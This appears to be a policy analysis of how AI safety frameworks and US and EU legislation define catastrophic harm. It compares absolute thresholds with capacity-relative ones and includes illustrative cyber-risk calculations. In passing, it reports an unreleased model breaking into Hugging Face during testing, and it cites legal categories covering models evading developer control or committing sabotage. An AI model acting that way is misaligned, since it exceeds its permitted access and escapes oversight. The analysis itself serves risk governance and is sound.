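# AI Catastrophe Thresholds: Absolute Harm or Harm Beyond Society's Capacity to Respond

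## Thresholds, harm and capacity: the terms of the question

An AI catastrophe threshold is the amount or kind of harm at which an outcome of AI use counts as catastrophic under a company's safety policy or a law. Companies and legislators usually set it as a fixed number of deaths or a fixed sum in dollars. Researchers who study earthquakes, floods and epidemics often ask instead whether the harm exceeds what the affected society can handle. The choice matters in practice because AI developers start from the harm they want to prevent when they work out which AI capabilities need safeguards.

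Suppose that attackers, with some help from an AI system, release the same toxic chemical in two countries, and that each release leaves 10,000 people in need of hospital treatment. Country A can treat all of them, but Country B can treat only 1,000. If 5% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients die (invented figures), A loses 500 people and B loses 50 + 4,500 = 4,550. The difference is due entirely to how many patients each country can treat. Someone who calls B's losses a catastrophe could point to the 4,550 deaths or to the 9,000 patients who went untreated. Both reasons apply here, but in other cases only one will, and a developer or legislator then has to decide which of them matters.

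### From harm to safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards each requires. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one.

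The reasoning inside a framework has five steps. It starts with a harm threshold, the amount or kind of harm that counts as severe or catastrophic. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets this at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Analysts then write a threat scenario, an account of how someone could cause that much harm with a model's help. In a biological weapon scenario, for example, a few people with basic training in biology might obtain a known pathogen, grow it and release it.

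Developers use the scenario to derive a capability threshold, the level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, a delay or a halt. Google DeepMind looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along a given path. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological threats.

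Developers then run evaluations to test how close a model is to the threshold. Anthropic, for example, has run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with such work. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Most of the policies METR compared also set conditions for halting deployment or development when safeguards fall short.

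Developers do not always follow these links in order. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two approaches in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts may start with a disastrous outcome and ask how AI could enable it, or start with a model's abilities and ask what harm could follow. The Forum recommends doing both.

It also describes a further check after the safeguards are in place, when the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision is based on the model's capabilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and "societal resilience", so it already depends partly on the state of the outside world. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the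 *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Harm, risk and capability thresholds

A harm threshold doesn't specify how likely the harm is. To account for likelihood, a developer needs a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the general form: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Regulators in other industries routinely use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

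In the biological example, the three kinds of threshold might read as follows:

- **Harm threshold:** an attack that kills thousands of people.
- **Risk threshold:** no model may raise the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.01 percentage points.
- **Capability threshold:** a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The 0.01 is an illustration; OpenAI has no such figure. A country that doubles its vaccine stock may lower the risk without changing the model's capability. The risk can also stay low after a model passes the capability threshold, because no malicious person has access to it.

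Koessler and colleagues would prefer developers to base decisions on risk, since risk is what society cares about, but they accept that nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes this partly to the lack of historical data and the possibility that AI systems may fail in unprecedented ways. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues found that frontier safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

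That gap makes it hard to trace a capability threshold back to a harm figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, gave OpenAI only partial credit for its definition of severe harm because the company had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to that definition. OpenAI does commit to building a threat model of severe harm for each category and setting thresholds from it, but a reader cannot work out how a capability threshold would change if "thousands" in the definition became "hundreds".

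Some developers include harm in the definition of a capability threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model can, among other things, automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

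The difference in wording also matters for capacity. If hospitals and banks became much better at recovering from attacks, expected harm would fall, and a model that had met Google DeepMind's condition might no longer meet it. The improvement would hardly affect whether a model met OpenAI's condition, except to the extent that it changed people's idea of a "reasonably hardened" target.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity

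Disaster researchers have terms for the part of the problem that lies outside the model. The standard definitions come from the *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (UN General Assembly, 2016). The UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed the report's recommendations that February. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies many of these terms to AI and adds adaptive capacity, a term from resilience research. The table applies the terms to an attack on hospital computers.

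| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | An event or process that can cause harm | Criminals use an AI system to write malware that locks hospital computers |
| Exposure | The people, property and systems that the hazard can reach | All hospitals that run the software under attack, and their patients |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make exposed people or systems more likely to suffer harm | Wards that cannot work without their digital records |
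| Coping capacity | Resources to respond and recover during and just after the event | Security staff on call, and the speed at which hospitals install patches |
| Adaptive capacity | The ability to reduce future harm through longer-term changes in policy, institutions or technology | Training more security specialists; requiring suppliers to build safer software |
| Resilience | The ability to resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from a hazard in good time while essential functions survive | Emergency wards stay open, and normal service returns within days |

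The UN definition of a hazard includes human activities but leaves out armed conflict, so it fits a criminal's attack better than one army's attack on another.

The line between vulnerability and coping capacity is harder to draw. A shortage of hospital beds makes a population more likely to suffer harm and also limits the response. Gandhi and colleagues put a health system's everyday capacity under vulnerability, and emergency services and medical stockpiles under coping capacity. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, which would have separated the two cleanly, but decided this would be too difficult in practice. Anyone adding scores for both therefore has to check that they haven't counted the same beds twice.

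"Coping capacity" is also too broad for a threshold, because a country may have plenty of surgeons but no antidote. The narrower term, response capacity, means coping capacity for one stated kind of harm, in one place and over one period, measured in units such as hospital beds or software patches per week. The period matters as much as the number. Hospitals that can admit 1,000 patients a day can admit 10,000 over ten days, which helps if the patients can wait, but victims of nerve gas need treatment immediately.

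### Two rules and two uses of capacity

Under an absolute rule, harm is catastrophic when it reaches a fixed quantity, such as a stated number of deaths or dollars in losses. A capacity-relative rule instead sets the threshold at the point where harm exceeds a named society's capacity to respond.

The table below adds two countries to the opening example and keeps the same death rates. The absolute rule sets the threshold at 1,000 deaths, and the capacity-relative rule sets it at the number of patients the country can treat.

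| Country | Patients | Can treat | Deaths | Absolute rule | Capacity-relative rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| B | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,550 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| C, a small island | 200 | 20 | 91 | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| D, a large country | 40,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic |

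The rules conflict on C and D. Unlike the absolute rule, the capacity-relative rule also requires someone to specify which society's capacity counts. If a neighbour lends B 9,000 beds, the number of patients exceeds B's own capacity but equals the two countries' combined capacity.

Capacity still matters under an absolute rule, because an analyst predicting the number of deaths in B has to know how many patients B can treat. Here capacity is an input to a harm estimate. The UN report uses it this way when it defines disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity.

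Anterola and colleagues offer a formula for AI misuse that shows where the input goes. For each route of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Patching computers before an attack lowers P. Treating the victims afterwards lowers h. With two attempts a year and a 1% chance of success (again invented figures), expected deaths come to 2 × 0.01 × 500 = 10 a year in A and 2 × 0.01 × 4,550 = 91 in B.

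Now suppose that a new model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. This adds 20 expected deaths a year in A and 182 in B. If the 1% already reflects what attackers can do with other available models and tools, these added deaths are the new model's marginal risk. The same model then poses about nine times as much marginal risk in B as in A.

In their central calculations for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI raises the number of attempts and, on some routes, the chance of success, and they hold h fixed. This simplification is reasonable, but it assumes that responders handle the extra attacks as well as they handled the old ones.

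Capacity can also be the threshold above which harm counts as catastrophic. The UN report comes close to this use in its note on the word "disaster", where it states that the effects "may test or exceed" a community's capacity to cope using its own resources. Because of the word "may", an event can meet the UN definition without exceeding anyone's capacity.

Growth in capacity affects the two uses differently. Suppose B builds enough hospitals to treat 9,000 more patients. If capacity is an input to the estimate, the estimate falls from 4,550 deaths to 500, while the absolute line stays at 1,000 deaths. If capacity is the yardstick, the line rises from 1,000 patients to 10,000, while the number of people who need treatment stays the same. B is no longer over the line under either rule.

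A careless capacity-relative rule could mix the two uses by comparing deaths after treatment with the capacity to treat. The new hospitals would then count twice, because they would both lower the deaths and raise the threshold. Comparing the need for treatment with the capacity to provide it, as the table does, avoids this.

Writers on AI have mostly treated capacity as an input to judgments about risk. Koessler and colleagues list societal preparedness among the factors besides capability that determine risk, and the Frontier Model Forum considers resilience when judging whether a deployment is acceptable. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that measures of capacity could help "guide risk thresholds", which might mean estimating risk better or tolerating more harm where a society can absorb it. Their example fits the first reading better, since it is that a model with some offensive cyber ability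 may deserve lower priority as a risk in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks.

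## What current frameworks and laws count as catastrophic

The harm thresholds now in use range from about 50 deaths to the destabilisation of the whole world. American legislators use fixed numbers, OpenAI uses rough orders of magnitude, Anthropic describes the outcome in words, and Google leaves "severe harm" undefined. None of them sets its threshold by what a society can respond to, but several take society's capacity into account when they choose which risks to cover or how well to protect a model.

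### The companies' definitions

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI deliberately set it high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through other safety work. Grave injuries count as much as deaths, so an attack that gravely injured 3,000 people and killed nobody would qualify.

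OpenAI has since decided to replace the document. On 18 August 2026, it announced that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. Both events concern capability and monitoring, not how many deaths count as severe.

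Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, gives no general figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. Anthropic applies "catastrophic risk" to the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its ordinary sense and addresses legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

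The policy is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons. One of its capability thresholds applies to models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It covers weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The pandemic killed millions of people, shut down economies and filled hospitals, and Anthropic doesn't specify which of these it means. If it means deaths, the level of harm is roughly a thousand times higher than OpenAI's. For known weapons, which people with basic technical training might make with a model's help, Anthropic requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

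Two other thresholds in the policy concern harms that can't be measured in deaths. One covers AI systems whose sabotage could make a later global catastrophe more likely. The other covers automated research fast enough to upset the global balance of power.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for Google DeepMind's models, sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026, added a glossary, but the glossary doesn't define severe harm. The framework's Critical Capability Levels mark the point where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and its new Tracked Capability Levels do the same for harm that is "significant but not severe". An attack that killed 500 people would fall below OpenAI's threshold, but nobody outside Google can tell whether Google would count it as severe.

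### The legal definitions

American legislators have set a much lower threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's own threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and at least 200 times higher for financial damage.

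OpenAI says its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the Preparedness Framework serves partly to advance the science and to reflect the company's own evolving practice. Their capability thresholds hardly differ, though. The compliance document sets a much lower harm threshold, but its "Tier 2" capability threshold for biology repeats the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold almost word for word. That may be reasonable if the same capability could lead to an attack of either size, but it suggests that the harm figure has had little influence on where OpenAI set the capability threshold.

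A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains a full definition. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the co-sponsors, and the bill tracker LegiScan (2026) shows its referral to committee on 23 July. A catastrophic risk under the bill is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

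- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Requiring a single incident narrows the definition considerably. A million separate AI-assisted thefts of $2,000 each would cost victims $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. A regulator could perhaps treat a coordinated campaign as one incident. Losses in share value don't count as property damage.

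The definition is broad in other respects. All four countries in the earlier table would cross a threshold of 50 deaths, including the small island, which lost 91 people, and Country A, which lost 500 although its hospitals treated everyone. A low absolute threshold therefore covers small disasters that overwhelm a small society, but also disasters that a large society can handle.

The bill would let officials raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies it covers, taking into account inflation and other factors, but this provision does not apply to the harm figures. If Congress left the $1 billion figure unchanged, inflation would gradually bring smaller disasters under the definition. A model that posed a catastrophic risk could still be acceptable under the bill if its developer had reduced that risk enough for the model's expected benefits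 to outweigh it.

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the American bills and found that they all use high thresholds, in the range of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

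Anthropic wants Congress to use figures of this size too. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53. A draft bill that it had shown to a few congressional offices leaked in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would allow a model to be blocked if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's head of federal affairs,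 who described the draft as a translation of the June proposals into legislative language that left out some of what the company wants in law.

The draft and the FRONTIER Act use the same numbers, but Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), judged the draft much weaker. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. The word "imminent" also matters, because a model that could help someone kill thousands of people after a year of laboratory work might pose no imminent risk on the day of its release.

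European rules cover more kinds of harm. CSIS lists infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental damage among them, all of which can occur without anyone dying. OpenAI's compliance document accordingly includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. A serious incident has already happened, whereas a systemic risk, the EU's term for the dangers these providers must assess and reduce, may never lead to harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the duty depends on the definition of a serious incident and remains legally uncertain. It suggests that this may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a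 library of shared software. The FRONTIER Act's equivalent term covers the theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody gets hurt. Legislators can thus set a much lower threshold for reporting an event than for calling it a catastrophe.

### Where capacity already appears

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk is net new if nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI. It is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel the severe harm immediately, or if the harm is inevitable because no feasible measures exist to remedy it.

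No one can reverse a death, so OpenAI's last criterion must concern the time between an event and its harm. Nerve gas can kill before help arrives. A virus may take months to spread, and the harm then depends on whether health services can stop it with vaccines, drugs or quarantine. In both cases OpenAI is considering society's ability to respond.

This still falls short of a capacity-relative rule. The criterion applies on top of the severity threshold, so an attack with 200 victims on a small island stays outside the framework however badly it overwhelms the hospitals. OpenAI also doesn't say how much response is enough. Doctors in Country B know how to treat the victims of the toxic chemical but have room for only 1,000 of the 10,000. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "irremediable" means that no treatment exists, which would exclude this harm, or that most victims cannot get treatment, which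 would include it.

The criterion has influenced what OpenAI tracks. In 2025 the company made AI self-improvement its own tracked category, partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities could be irremediable. It dropped persuasion because its risks did not fit the framework's criteria, and added that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed.

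Society's capacity to respond also appears in OpenAI's reasons for its "Critical" biology threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. OpenAI warns that the spread of this ability could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards". Weak defences help explain why the estimated harm is so large. But as with OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, better defences would not change whether a model met the condition, and OpenAI would still have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

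Google considers society's capacity to respond when it advises developers on how well to protect model weights from theft. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it argues that automated defence and "social adaptation" could limit the damage after a theft, so the strongest security would probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile. For manipulation, it cites the slower pace of the harm and the viability of social defences. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it cites the difficulty of building defences as a reason for stronger security.

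Google nevertheless recommends the same level of security in all three areas. The people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources, and Google considers them unlikely to manage a sophisticated theft, which offsets the added risk from society's lack of defences.

Google treats the loss of capacity as part of the harm from automated AI research. It worries that models capable of such research could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The theft of such a model might kill nobody but still leave governments less time to prepare for more dangerous ones. Google says that unrestricted access to a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers "could be catastrophic if there is no effective way of defending" against the systems that followed. This is the closest the three companies' frameworks come to a capacity-relative rule,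 because whether the event is catastrophic depends on the available defences. However, Google uses it to justify exceptional security, not to set the capability threshold, which depends on whether the model can do the researchers' work at a comparable cost.

Anthropic mostly approaches the subject through reversibility. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, irreversible sabotage by an AI system generally means sabotage that nobody notices, so what counts as irreversible depends on people's ability to detect it. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals focus on risks that are severe and "difficult to reverse". A separate part, addressed to governments, calls for disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, but the proposed definition of catastrophic risk would not depend on how much of this governments built.

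### Marginal risk clauses

All three companies also let other developers' behaviour affect their decisions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

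Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in its 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors.

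These clauses compare a model with other models to establish whether holding it back would make any difference. That comparison doesn't measure how bad the total harm would be or whether anyone could cope with it. Suppose that a country can treat 1,000 victims of chemical attacks a year, that existing models already lead to 950 victims, and that a new model would add 100 (invented figures). The new model would raise the harm from existing models by about a tenth, but the country would then have 50 more victims than it can treat. If ten developers each released such a model, each could truthfully describe its own contribution as small.

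None of the three clauses mentions society's capacity to respond, though a developer could include it in the comparison by estimating how many deaths the extra victims would lead to. Google comes closest by listing the historical severity of related events as a relevant factor, since past severity partly reflects how well people coped.

The companies use a different baseline when they set capability thresholds. OpenAI defines its "High" biology threshold relative to the tools of 2021, and Google defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents each new model from looking harmless just because it is only slightly better than the last. The FRONTIER Act has a similar protection. It exempts information that is publicly accessible in much the same form, but only from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose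 AI model. Instructions available only from a rival's chatbot would still count towards catastrophic risk.

### Where each text falls

Current practice is mixed, but American laws mostly define catastrophe by an absolute amount of harm. The table lists the threshold in each text separately from the role that society's capacity to respond plays in it.

| Text | Harm threshold | Use of capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
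| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Absolute: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | An extra condition for tracking a severe risk; an input to the case for the Critical biology threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Descriptive: existential threats or global destabilisation; COVID-19 as the measure for novel weapons | Indirect, through the idea of irreversible sabotage |
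| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Undefined | An input to security advice; loss of capacity counts as a harm |
| California's SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | Absolute: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | None in the threshold |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Absolute: more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, in one incident | None in the threshold |
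| Anthropic's leaked draft bill, October 2026 | Absolute: the same figures, for imminent risks | None in the threshold |
| EU rules, as CSIS describes them | Several kinds of harm, including harm to rights, infrastructure and the environment | Indirect, through the disruption of infrastructure |

Anthropic's phrase "fundamental destabilization of global systems" is the hardest to classify. It could be capacity-relative, since a system that loses its stability has, in a sense, met a shock it could not absorb, but it could equally describe damage above some very large absolute size. To turn it into a working capacity-relative rule, Anthropic would have to specify which systems it means, what response they can mount and how quickly they must recover.

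## Absolute harm: from a harm figure to a capability threshold

If the threshold for catastrophe is a fixed number of deaths or dollars, a developer doesn't have to decide what a society can handle. But that number measures harm, and the developer has to make decisions about a model, so someone must work out how capable a model can become before it causes that much harm. The most detailed public attempt to do this covers cyberattacks. Its dollar estimate rests mostly on assumptions, and its proposed capability threshold doesn't depend on that estimate.

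### Working backwards from a limit

Koessler and colleagues described the general approach in 2024. They borrowed it from American nuclear regulators, who use limits on risk to decide which safety measures a plant needs. A developer first sets a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to harm. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level of capability where the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold.

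At the time, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Koessler and colleagues warned that this approach can make capability thresholds too strict, because a capable model may still pose little risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns the approach into six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into quantities they can estimate, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick tests of AI ability, ask experts how each test result would change each quantity, and combine the answers. For example, they might ask how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malware if it has access to a model and a certain task is the hardest coding task that model can solve. Asking this about roughly five tasks of increasing difficulty gives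 a curve relating test results to risk.

A small example comes from Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Ten ransomware gangs each attempt 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator allows AI to add no more than $100 million a year to this figure. If AI affects only the success rate, the added harm would reach that limit when the rate rose from 6.4% to about 12.7%. The developer then sets the capability threshold at the test result where experts expect gangs to succeed that often.

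Analysts can also start with a capability and estimate the harm it would cause. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers self-spreading malware that destroys data. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the "elite exploits" such worms need, the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. Under a harm limit of $1 billion a year, that capability would cross the threshold.

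### The cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cybercrime as a whole. They use the formula from the first section, attempts × chance of success × harm per success, and subtract what would have happened without AI:

added harm = sum over all types of attack of (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 stands for a world with the model and 0 for a world without AI. They then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for public access through an online service.

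Their baseline is $500 billion a year, taken from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). That total combines about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in business losses and clean-up costs, and $100 billion in spending on defence. The 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack. They then estimated the effect of giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

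| Type of attack | Attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Baseline harm | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password phishing | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15bn |
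| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware, large organisations | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100bn | 10% | 60% | $12bn |
| Data theft, large organisations | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | $50bn | 10% | 60% | $6bn |
| Unknown flaws in well-defended systems | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | $25bn | 5% | 1% | $0.06bn |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35bn | 5% | 1% | $0.18bn |
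| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18bn | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01bn |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12bn | 2% | 0.1% | under $0.01bn |
| Total | | | | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

In the first row, for example, AI adds 16 million phishing attempts, 12% of them succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $19.2 billion. AI lowers the success rates for the most difficult attacks because the newcomers it attracts mostly fail.

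The release factor then changes the total. Open weights, which anyone can download and modify, double the harm. Filters on dangerous requests cut it by about 40%. "Trusted" access, which requires identity checks, cuts it by more than 99% overall. The share of harm that remains under trusted access ranges from 0.1% for the least skilled criminals to 9% for state attackers, who are better at posing as legitimate customers.

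| Release | Added harm, $100bn baseline | Added harm, $500bn baseline | Added harm, $1,000bn baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Public access | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Trusted access | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use only | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

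Anterola and colleagues compare these results with $1 billion a year, a figure they take from California's law. To stay below that figure on the central estimate, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what a public release gives them.

### Which numbers are assumptions

Only two of the inputs, the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate against large organisations, have much outside evidence behind them. The 60% is how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining inputs themselves, including the number of attempts, the harm per success, the increases due to AI and every release factor. They present the results as an illustration and ask others to replace their numbers with data.

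They chose the baseline figures so that the rows would add up to $500 billion, and some of the results look odd. The last row implies 1.2 successful attacks a year that cost $10 billion each. Lukosiute and colleagues give $10 billion as a high-end estimate for WannaCry, the worldwide ransomware outbreak of 2017, and no one has seen attacks of that size every year.

The $500 billion figure is uncertain. Lukosiute and colleagues estimated worldwide losses to businesses from a British survey. They multiplied the cost of each firm's worst incident by three to allow for its other incidents, which they call a subjective judgement, and then scaled the result up by GDP. For individuals, they started from an American survey of six kinds of online crime and divided the losses by 30%, the share of all such crime that those six kinds made up in 2019. They estimate that this share was 14% in 2024, and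 using that figure would raise losses to individuals from about $200 billion to about $440 billion.

The 60% is also open to dispute. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the chances of success at each stage of an attack, using figures from Barrett and colleagues, they got 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold gap unresolved. With the lower rate, the total would fall to about $52 billion.

Another simplification lowers the total. The formula allows for AI making existing attacks more successful, but the table counts only the extra attempts. If the original 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, phishing would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

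Despite all this, the conclusion about public access is fairly robust. The added harm stays above $1 billion even with the lowest baseline, and on the central estimate the conclusion would fail only if the assumed effects of AI were about 68 times too large. The conclusion about trusted access is much weaker because it depends on release factors that nobody has measured.

The calculation still doesn't produce the capability threshold. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion a year in harm, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and common malware. Working backwards from $1 billion would therefore put the threshold at a much weaker model, perhaps one that merely writes good phishing emails.

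Anterola and colleagues instead propose a lowest threshold that applies when a model completes the simulated attack at all, within a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). No model had done this before 2026, and they argue that the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they use, a single success is always enough. This may be a sensible threshold, since a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself is a new kind of danger. But as with OpenAI's two documents, the capability threshold would be the same if the harm figure were ten times higher.

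### Where the capacity to respond comes in

In the formula, response capacity is part of h, the harm per success, because the harm from an attack depends on how quickly people can contain it and restore their systems. Anterola and colleagues hold h fixed.

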